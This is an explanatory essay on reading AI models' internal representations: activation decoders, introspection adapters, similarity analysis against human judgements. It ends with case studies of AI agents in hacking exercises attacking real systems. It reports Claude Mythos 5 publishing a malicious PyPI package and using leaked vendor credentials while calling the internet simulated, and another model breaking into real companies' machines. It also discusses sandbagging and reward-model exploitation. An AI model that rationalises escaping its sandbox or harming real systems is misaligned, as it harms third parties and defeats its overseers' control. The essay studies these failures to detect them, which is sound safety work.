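Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a decoded belief more directly. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer, the description had probably captured something that the model used in its choice. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public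 interface.

The researchers prefer decoding activations to asking the model afterwards, because a question could prompt it to make new inferences. They suggest that a decoder with only one activation has less opportunity to make them. That seems right compared with having the full transcript, though one late activation can summarise a lot of text.

### Adapters that report what training changed

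Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool that makes a model describe its own trained behaviour. They began with a base model M and trained many versions of it, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, so that any version with the adapter attached would describe its behaviour when asked. For a version with changes Δᵢ, a question x and the correct description y, training minimised

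−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where A is the adapter. A later stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, an auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. False reports were common in a harder case, where the behaviour was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Two sandbagging models reported something like sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but models that weren't sandbagging also did so in 15.8% of theirs. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which would raise an auditor's suspicion from 5% to roughly 10%.

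*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the adapter's task as reporting the difference between a trained model's weights and the base model's. This difference excludes any fault the base model already has. When Shenoy and colleagues put a behaviour into the base model before training the adapter, the rate of correct reports dropped from 22–26% to 8–10%. An adapter is also unsuited to the engineer's question about one database, because it describes how a model tends to behave, not how it represented the situation at a given moment.

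Developers have begun to rely on tools that read activations partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations. Given the error rates above, evaluating these tools seems at least as urgent as deploying them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

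### Categories that people have no word for

An agent might sort databases in a way that matches no human distinction. A probe trained on people's labels can't reveal this, because it detects only the category that the labels define. A decoder might, because it can combine words freely. Training rewards an autoencoder for using an unusual phrase if that helps to reconstruct the activation. But the autoencoder first learns to imitate summaries written in human terms, and training also penalises text that strays too far from ordinary language.

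The best evidence so far comes from a model that Anthropic trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model learned about 52 such biases from documents about a fictitious study. An introspection adapter applied to an open version of this model revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder did reveal the aim in the original model, sometimes by naming the study, although the autoencoder's training text did not include those documents. This shows that a decoder can find a concept missing from its training text. However, the concept had a name in the model's training documents, and the autoencoder started as a copy of that model.

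Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions, so the information in the descriptions lies mostly in their ordinary meaning. A category that is hard to describe would more likely be in the 20% to 40% of the variation that the reconstructions miss, which also includes much that is merely too detailed to fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be impossible to verbalize, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Tools that read out single words have an even narrower vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that is better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but it too presents them as words.

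A direct test would start with a category that nobody has named. Researchers could train a model to approve or refuse deletions by an arbitrary combination of a server's age, size and location, without ever stating the rule. They would then

1. train a linear probe to predict the model's own decisions from its activations, using no human labels;
2. decode the same activations into words;
3. give people only the descriptions and ask them to predict the decisions;
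4. compare the two on new servers.

If the probe is right 95% of the time and the readers 60%, the activations contain a distinction that the decoder's words don't convey. If the readers do nearly as well as the probe, the decoder has put an unnamed category into words. The engineer can run the same comparison on a working agent, using its real decisions about databases. The engineer can also sort the servers along the probe's direction w to see which ones the agent treats as alike, although this won't explain what the agent distinguishes.

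## Comparing the model's representation with people's

Suppose the engineer finds a state that separates live databases from test copies, and removing it changes both what the agent answers and what it deletes. The agent then represents something about the database and uses it, but it may still classify some databases differently from people. An aligned representation separates and groups situations as people's representations do and plays a similar role in guiding action. To test for one, the engineer has to collect judgements from both people and the agent and compare which situations each treats as alike.

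### What people represent when they understand a situation

Psychologists use the term situation model for a person's integrated mental representation of a described state of affairs. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, distinguish it from memory for the words. They describe an experiment by Bransford and colleagues in which people heard that three turtles were resting on a log while a fish swam beneath "them". Many later thought they had heard "it", meaning the log, which describes the same scene. People rarely made this mistake when the turtles were resting beside the log, where changing the word changes the scene. People had remembered the scene but lost some of the wording.

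A situation model also differs from a schema, which represents a type of situation. Someone can know how restaurant visits usually go without knowing anything about last Thursday's lunch. Similarly, the agent that always replies "live" may have a schema for deletions but no model of this particular server.

According to *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, readers connect the events of a story along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality. For the engineer's agent, these would cover when customers last used the database, which machine it is on, whose records it holds, what the command would do and what the engineer wants. An agent could match people on some dimensions but not others. Zwaan and Radvansky complained that nearly all experiments on people had examined one dimension at a time. A single overall score for a model has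 a similar weakness, because it can hide a failure on one dimension.

The list comes from research on stories, whose readers seldom have to decide what they are allowed to do or whether the events are staged. Anyone studying agents should add permission and reality to the list.

### Representational similarity analysis

People's judgements and a network's activations have no common units, so an investigator can't compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis compares the relations among items instead. If people and the model both treat A as closer to B than to C, they agree on that relation, however each represents A. The steps are:

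1. Choose n situations.
2. Ask people which are alike. In the common odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two, which counts as a vote that the remaining pair is similar.
3. Put people's dissimilarity for every pair into an n × n table.
4. Build the same table for the model, from its own odd-one-out choices or from its activations. For activation vectors a and b, a common measure is the cosine distance, 1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖).
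5. Keep only the upper triangle of each table, since the lower one repeats it and the diagonal compares each item with itself. This leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers per table. Correlate the two lists, usually with Spearman's ρ.
6. Split the people into two groups and correlate their tables in the same way. This estimates the noise ceiling for the model's score.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The server orders-prod is in daily use, and old-prod is a production server that nobody has used in years. The server orders-test is an ordinary test copy, while support-test is a test copy that the support team now uses for real customers. When the engineer asks whether customers would lose anything if each server were wiped, people and the agent both say yes for orders-prod and support-test and no for the other two. Every answer is right. The dissimilarities, from 0 (the same) to 10 (nothing in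 common), are nevertheless quite different:

| Pair | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| orders-prod and support-test | 2 | 7 |
| old-prod and orders-test | 3 | 6 |
| orders-test and support-test | 6 | 3 |
| old-prod and support-test | 7 | 8 |
| orders-prod and old-prod | 8 | 2 |
| orders-prod and orders-test | 9 | 9 |

With six pairs, Spearman's ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. The rank differences d are 3, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 0, so Σd² is 28 and ρ is 0.20. If two groups of people disagreed only about the order of two neighbouring pairs, the ρ between their rankings would be 0.94.

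People group the servers by whether customers depend on them, while the agent groups them by name. The agent could still answer all four questions correctly because each question mentioned customers. The difference would matter if the engineer approved wiping old-prod and told the agent to do the same with the most similar server, because the agent would choose orders-prod.

Four situations are too few for a real study. Forty would give 780 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each situation appears in 39 of them. To find out how high ρ could be by chance, the engineer should shuffle the situations' labels in one table many times, recalculating ρ after each shuffle.

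The method also assumes that each pair has one fixed dissimilarity, but people's judgements can depend on context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, which people may pair with milk when the third item is a table, since both are food, but not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The table of dissimilarities averages over such contexts. It also treats A as being as similar to B as B is to A. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human judgements break the rules that distances obey.

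### Studies of objects

Most of the evidence concerns objects and single words, not situations. The largest study, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024), compared 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by people about 1,854 everyday objects with the same number from each of two models. People and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 judged pictures of the objects, while ChatGPT-3.5 judged written descriptions.

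Du and colleagues summarised each set of judgements with 66 dimensions, such as how food-related or animal-related an object is. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with one of people's. People relied more on colour, shape and texture, and the models divided some categories more finely, for example into frozen treats and hot drinks. ChatGPT had no pictures, which may explain part of this. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for about 4,442 word concepts. Language models matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor ones.

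The score depended on how Du and colleagues measured the similarities between objects in the model. For Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text, the table built from its choices correlated 0.70 with people's, but the one built from its activations correlated only 0.42. The activations came from the part of the network that processes images, so later parts may have organised the objects more as people do. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. But Llama's two tables correlated only 0.55 with each other, so they matched people's about equally well in partly different ways.

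A model's answers may not all reflect the same conceptual structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured similarities between concepts by having people and GPT-3 list features, judge triplets and rate pairs. People's similarities were consistent across the tasks, but GPT-3's changed with the task. GPT-3 is a very old model, but the check is worth repeating on any newer model before comparing it with people.

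Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three images, and tested several vision models on the same task. In some sets the images came from very different categories, in some they all came from one category, and in others two came from one category and the third from another. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people. Guessing would score 33%. Human agreement is how often one person matched the majority of the others.

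| Triplets | Original models | Human agreement | After training on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

A model can score above human agreement because the majority choice averages out individual quirks. The original models did well at category boundaries but badly on broad relations. One placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one model to people's judgements and used it to generate a much larger set of judgements for the others. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained models were also better than the originals at classifying images from a single example per category. This suggests that how a model groups things affects how it handles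 new cases, which is why an agent's grouping of databases matters.

### Social scenes and moral cases

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) comes closest to testing situations. Garcia and Isik showed 245 participants three-second clips of two people interacting, told them to focus on what the two people were doing, and collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements of 250 clips. They compared these judgements with representations from video models and from language models that turn a one-sentence caption into a vector.

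On 50 clips reserved for testing, the best caption model had an R² of 0.134 and the best video model 0.124. The noise ceiling, the most any model could be expected to score, was 0.213. These are squared rank correlations, and the unsquared values are about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.46. The caption model therefore reached 63% of the ceiling. The ceiling is low, probably in part because the test had only 368 triplets.

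Text may also leave out things that people notice. When Garcia and Isik trained a video model on people's judgements, its R² rose from 0.058 to 0.165. When they trained it in the same way on the similarities between captions, its R² reached only 0.123. The caption models were small, specialised networks that saw one sentence per clip, so we can't infer from this result how a large language model would sort the clips.

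Recent large models do well on tests that score their answers about social situations. *NICE* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts' rankings better than people did, averaging 0.75 against 0.70. But the models and people were strongest on different dimensions, and people were nine points ahead on the dimension that was hardest for both. A model can therefore judge social situations better than most people do without judging them in the same way.

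*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares five language models' ratings with people's on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality and how social something is. Some of these dimensions are on Zwaan and Radvansky's list. However, the paper's tables show how similar the dimensions are to each other, and two raters could agree that causality and time are similar while disagreeing about which situations are alike.

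For moral cases, much of the work uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' activations separate these foundations much as human labels do, and calls the result "isomorphic to human judgment". That description seems too strong, because a model can separate the foundations without relating them to one another as people do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also finds that the foundations are separable, but does not find the two groups the theory predicts, with care and fairness in one and the rest in the other. But the theory may be wrong about people, so a model that departs from it could still resemble them.

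Components labelled as moral may also have little to do with the distinction between moral and non-moral cases. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on moral cases, each paired with a matched non-moral one, such as the same harm falling on oneself instead of on others. One group of components that researchers had labelled as moral affected both cases in a pair alike in 55 of 56 comparisons. However, the models responded differently to the moral case in 11 of 28 behavioural comparisons. In those 11, the distinction was presumably elsewhere in the network, and comparing the labelled components with people's judgements would have missed it.

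### Whether capable models converge on one representation

One general reason to expect models to represent situations as people do is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared model of the world as the networks grow more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. If the world's structure also shapes people's representations, capable models should come to represent the world much as people do. But the tests of the hypothesis compare models with other models, so the resemblance to people remains an inference.

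Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe and extend the original test. It uses 1,024 images with captions. For each item i, one finds the k images nearest to its image in a vision model, N_V(i), and the k captions nearest to its caption in a language model, N_L(i). The score is the average share of neighbours in common,

s = (1/n) Σ |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)|/k.

Stronger language models had scored higher with k = 10, as the hypothesis predicts. Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, which means that the two shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

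Koepke and colleagues then increased the number of candidates to 15 million. Items now had much closer neighbours in each model, and the score between vision and language models fell to 0.008. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The score between vision and language models hardly changed when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the set. The models therefore had similar broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. When the researchers ranked language models by reasoning benchmarks, the most recent ones no longer followed the upward trend.

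The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of items. On another set of images with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agreed with language models 83% to 92% as much as they agreed with each other, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which mostly reflects the broadest differences among items. The figure was only 51% to 58% by representational similarity analysis, which takes account of the whole ordering.

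Some measures also rise with the size of the network. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, and that deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

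(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The team joined all the items in each model into a single network, using the shortest total length of links, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure of large-scale structure also rose with ability after the correction. Agreement weakened, and the trend flattened, as they required the lengths of the links to match more exactly. Koepke and colleagues object that neighbourhoods of ten among about a thousand items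 are coarse, so the local agreement Gröger found may be the same broad overlap.

These results support some convergence on broad relations and give much less support for convergence on fine ones, such as the difference between a live database and a test copy of it. Language models agree closely with each other even within categories (0.94 to 0.98 in Koepke's comparison of six), but they learn from similar text, so they could all share a way of sorting databases that differs from people's.

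A similarity score can't show that a model uses the information in its activations. Showing that requires interventions like those described earlier. A low score doesn't rule out use either. For example, an agent's activations might vary mostly with the servers' names and only slightly with whether customers depend on them. Its table would then look unlike people's, even if that slight variation determined which servers it deleted.

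### Why unusual situations are more informative

Near-perfect agreement on ordinary cases can be weak evidence that a model represents situations as people do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and four models to rate 30 acts from earlier studies on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings correlated .97 to .99 with people's. But people had rated every act either clearly good or clearly bad. Based on the published averages, a rater that gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have reached .99.

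Schröder and colleagues then altered the meaning of each item by changing a few words. The correlations fell to between .46 and .64. The table shows average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini for three of the items.

| Act | People: original → reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
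| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

On average, a slight rewording that changed the scene moved people's ratings by 2.2 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.2, so it responded to the meaning, though less than people did. GPT-4o-mini's result is the reverse of the turtle experiment, in which people ignored a change of wording that left the scene the same.

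Some of the reworded items are strange, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, but the instructions told the models that these were not mistakes. The four models tested are now old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering, so the drop may be a different size in current models. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text and not of meaning, but tests of four older models are not enough to establish this. Their design is still good, because it changes the situation and keeps almost everything else the same.

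The engineer can estimate how much more they can learn from an unusual case than from an ordinary one. Suppose the agent judges a server either by whether customers depend on it or by its name. On an ordinary server, either method might give the right answer 95% of the time, so right answers leave the odds between the two methods unchanged, however many there are. On a server with a misleading name, the agent might be right 90% of the time if it goes by whether customers depend on the server, and 10% of the time if it goes by the name. Each right answer on such a server multiplies the odds in favour of the first method by nine.

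Novel cases also prevent the agent from repeating a judgement that appears in its training text. They work best when people agree about them, because a model's disagreement with people is then informative. Borderline cases, on which people disagree, need a different comparison. For example, neither "live" nor "test copy" is clearly right for a test copy that one former customer might still open, so the engineer should check whether the agent is unsure when people are. Muttenthaler and colleagues made this comparison using people's response times as a sign of doubt. For images from very different categories, the original models' uncertainty was at most weakly correlated with people's response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After training on human-like judgements, the correlations were about 0.5.

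The engineer could start with a description of one server and write versions that each change a single fact in as few words as possible: who uses the server, when they last used it, what deleting it would destroy, why the engineer wants it deleted, whether anyone has approved the deletion, or whether the system is real. Other versions should change many words but keep the facts the same. The engineer can then compare the agent's table with people's and with a third table that records only how similar the descriptions' wording is. If the agent's table matches the wording table better than it matches people's, its correct answers about ordinary servers are a poor guide to what it will do with an unusual one.

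## A full case: a model that called the real internet a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic applied most of these methods to one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking exercise while describing them as simulated. The case resembles that of the engineer's agent, which also had to distinguish a real system from a copy.

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. According to them, the model, Mythos 5, had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. It then decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, because it expected the fictional company to install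 the package.

The model spent most of the run trying to get the account it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's database.

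### Two accounts of the same reasoning

The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, said that Mythos 5 believed the registry was part of the simulation, citing the model's chain of thought. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates and took the date, 2026, as proof of staging, although the certificates and the date were both genuine.

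Anthropic concluded that this incident and two others were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program around the model. But Anthropic added that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of this on September 9. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and recklessness (tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

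In July the investigators already knew the model's statements were false. But they were wrong to assume that the statements reported an internal state and that this state explained the attack. A false answer needs as much checking as a correct one before anyone uses it to explain an action.

### The same evidence, alone and in context

The investigators first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet at all. They showed separate copies of the model the result of each command, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases can't be 1% of 1,881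 actions, so the percentages presumably cover a subset of about 270.)

This gap exists partly because the copies had to answer "real" or "simulated", while the working model didn't have to comment. But even when the working model did take a position on a result, it called the result real only about 1.5% of the time.

The copies also lacked some legitimate evidence. The working model had read in its instructions that it had no internet access, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. Suppose the odds started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system. It would then be reasonable to call the first few results simulated, but after ten independent results the odds would be about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The ten results may count for less than that, because a faithful replica of the internet would produce all of them.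 Still, the instructions can justify the model's early readings much better than its failure to reconsider over hundreds of actions. Researchers could test how much of the gap the instructions explain by showing each result to a fresh copy together with the original instructions.

The test does establish that Mythos 5 had the ability to draw the distinction, but not that the working model drew it silently.

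### Answers at different points in the run

The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the plan (about action 70) | about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | about 60% |
| By about action 250 | about 15% |
| Between the two summaries (about actions 870 to 1,690), including publication | near 0% |
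| After the second summary | about 40%, then about 30% |

Mythos 5 was therefore most likely to give the right answer around the time it committed to the plan, and almost never gave it when it published the package. Anthropic takes the decline as further evidence that context biased the model's interpretation.

The jump near action 1,690 came when a summary replaced the transcript so far, most likely because the summary left out some of the model's earlier statements that everything was simulated. If so, the answers depended partly on statements about the situation in the transcript, and not only on what the commands had revealed.

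The model's answers also depended on wording, and a general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different reply from a pointed one about the real internet. When the investigators described their question as a private note that operators would not read, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But promising privacy also implies that there is something to confess. One could separate these explanations by asking the same private question in an exercise that really is simulated. If admissions of real-world harm doubled there as well, the wording would be producing them. Acknowledgements were also slightly less common just after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

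Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5% to between 1% and 2%, and called the earlier figure a lazy hedge.

Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief to report, but it may have had none and made a new estimate to suit each question. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the model received no new evidence between the two questions, only a challenge to its plan, and it usually changed its estimate and kept the plan.

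### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

The investigators then edited the transcript and let the model continue. They replayed five turns from action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. In some replays they added signs of a real system, such as realistic certificate details, and in others they added signs of a simulation.

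At action 67, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45%. The model must therefore have done both in at least 33% of the replays with those signs (88% + 45% − 100%). In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". At action 58 the model acted outside its sandbox more often, in 74% to 89% of replays, but the added signs made no clear difference there either.

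The edits changed the model's answers to a direct question less than they changed its chain of thought. At the end of these replays, the investigators asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 10% of unedited replays, 17% of those with signs of a real system and 3% of those with signs of a simulation. The first two figures have overlapping margins of error. The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the 88% that Mythos 5 had reached in the stopped transcript at about action 70. The wording of the questions or the few actions between them may explain the difference, but a result this sensitive can't reliably show how often the model believed its actions might have real effects.

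The model's behaviour did change after one edit, in which the investigators added a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5, then, could give correct answers, but not reliably. What it wrote about the target changed with the evidence, which supports the claim that its statements depended on an internal state that tracked the situation. It is harder to say whether the same state guided its actions. The flat rate of 45% doesn't settle this, because a high threshold for stopping would produce the same result. Suppose the edits raised the model's internal estimate that the target was real from 2% to 30%, and that it stops only above 90%. It would start to write that the target might be real but carry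 on as before, even though one state drove both its statements and its actions. The model's response to the explicit notice fits this explanation. Replays with several intermediate strengths of evidence would test it, because the attacks should drop sharply at some strength if the explanation is right.

Even if a high threshold is the explanation, Mythos 5 didn't treat the situation as people would. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that they were attacking strangers would normally class the situation as real and stop to check, but Mythos 5 classed it as simulated. It never ran systematic tests of its surroundings after reaching the internet. In five places, it responded to signs that the situation was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though none of those five steps was itself harmful.

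The model's recent activity also weakened the effect of what it had read. The investigators inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the agent's own work were enough to override a clear instruction in most replays. An engineer who asks the agent about the database and gets a good answer can't assume that the answer will still influence the agent a few commands later.

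Replays also have weaknesses. They began partway through, so some of the bad behaviour may have been the model continuing a pattern already in the text. In the longer ones, another Claude model invented the results of commands. Language models also classified most of the outputs in the assessment. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, where a grader's consistent errors largely cancel, and advises more caution about any single rate.

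### What the activation decoders added

Mythos 5 might have represented the internet as real without writing that it was real. The investigators looked for this with natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model called its environment simulated, it wrote no hedges such as "probably" or "perhaps", but the template lens found signs of such words at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

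In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was real. In one, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the description was of a real page that had loaded. The investigators counted only cases where the model's surrounding text did not call the environment real, so that the decoder could not simply repeat it.

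That precaution does not cover the command results the model had also read. These came from real and often well-known services, so text inversion could still have produced the signal. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a page that loaded without an error. A model that represents what it sees as a replica must still represent the real thing being copied. It would help to know how often the decoder outputs "real" in a convincing simulated exercise. If that figure were also near 19%, the 44 cases would not be evidence that the model represented the internet as real.

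The investigators also decoded the model's answers to their questions. In 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, a signal of rationalisation appeared in at least three of five decodings. One description of the model included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic itself suggests that the phrase may fairly describe the text and reveal nothing hidden, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards.

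The assessment calls these results inconclusive on their own, and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Even "weakly" may overstate the evidence from the rationalisation signals, since 96% of the answers had none.

### A simpler source for the belief

The fixed expectation that might explain Mythos 5's errors in the UK incident could apply here too. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company says that its models may therefore lean towards thinking they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming, correctly, that a website or application was fake. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox anyway".

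A learned expectation would explain why the model readily said "simulation", but not why it kept its plan after admitting doubts. The investigators did not find a single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. They found that biased reasoning decreased with more training on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version that Anthropic released.

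### A model that tested its surroundings

In another incident, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost its intended target when that machine shut down automatically. The model found the open internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica, mistook unrelated companies' machines for other competitors' targets, and broke into one of them. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

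In July, Anthropic had cited that stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, but the replays suggested it was lucky. When the investigators restarted the model at the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped or scaled back in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the replays that continued for ten actions would always continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

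The model was better at running tests than at drawing conclusions from them. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone labelled 66% as real. In 75% of replays of the same period, it concluded that the internet was simulated.

The model's actions followed its stated conclusion much more closely than Mythos 5's did. It stopped in every replay when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, in 14% of replays when the opening was neutral, and in none when the opening called the environment simulated. This is good evidence that what the model writes about whether its environment is real can guide what it does, but weaker evidence about the original run, because the investigators wrote these openings. When the model could give up the whole task without penalty, it did so in every replay that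 started just after it lost its target and in 40% of those that started during the period of testing.

So the model went wrong mostly in judging its situation from the evidence, and less in acting on that judgement. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but then carried on in 210 of those cases, usually because it considered the target simulated. Its answers and actions were consistent, because the question asked it to assume that the target was real, which it had failed to recognise for itself.

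When asked whether its handling of the evidence was biased, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real. But the question was leading, because it began with the claim that the model had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away the rest.

### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that company instead, downloading and altering users' records. The same mistake occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

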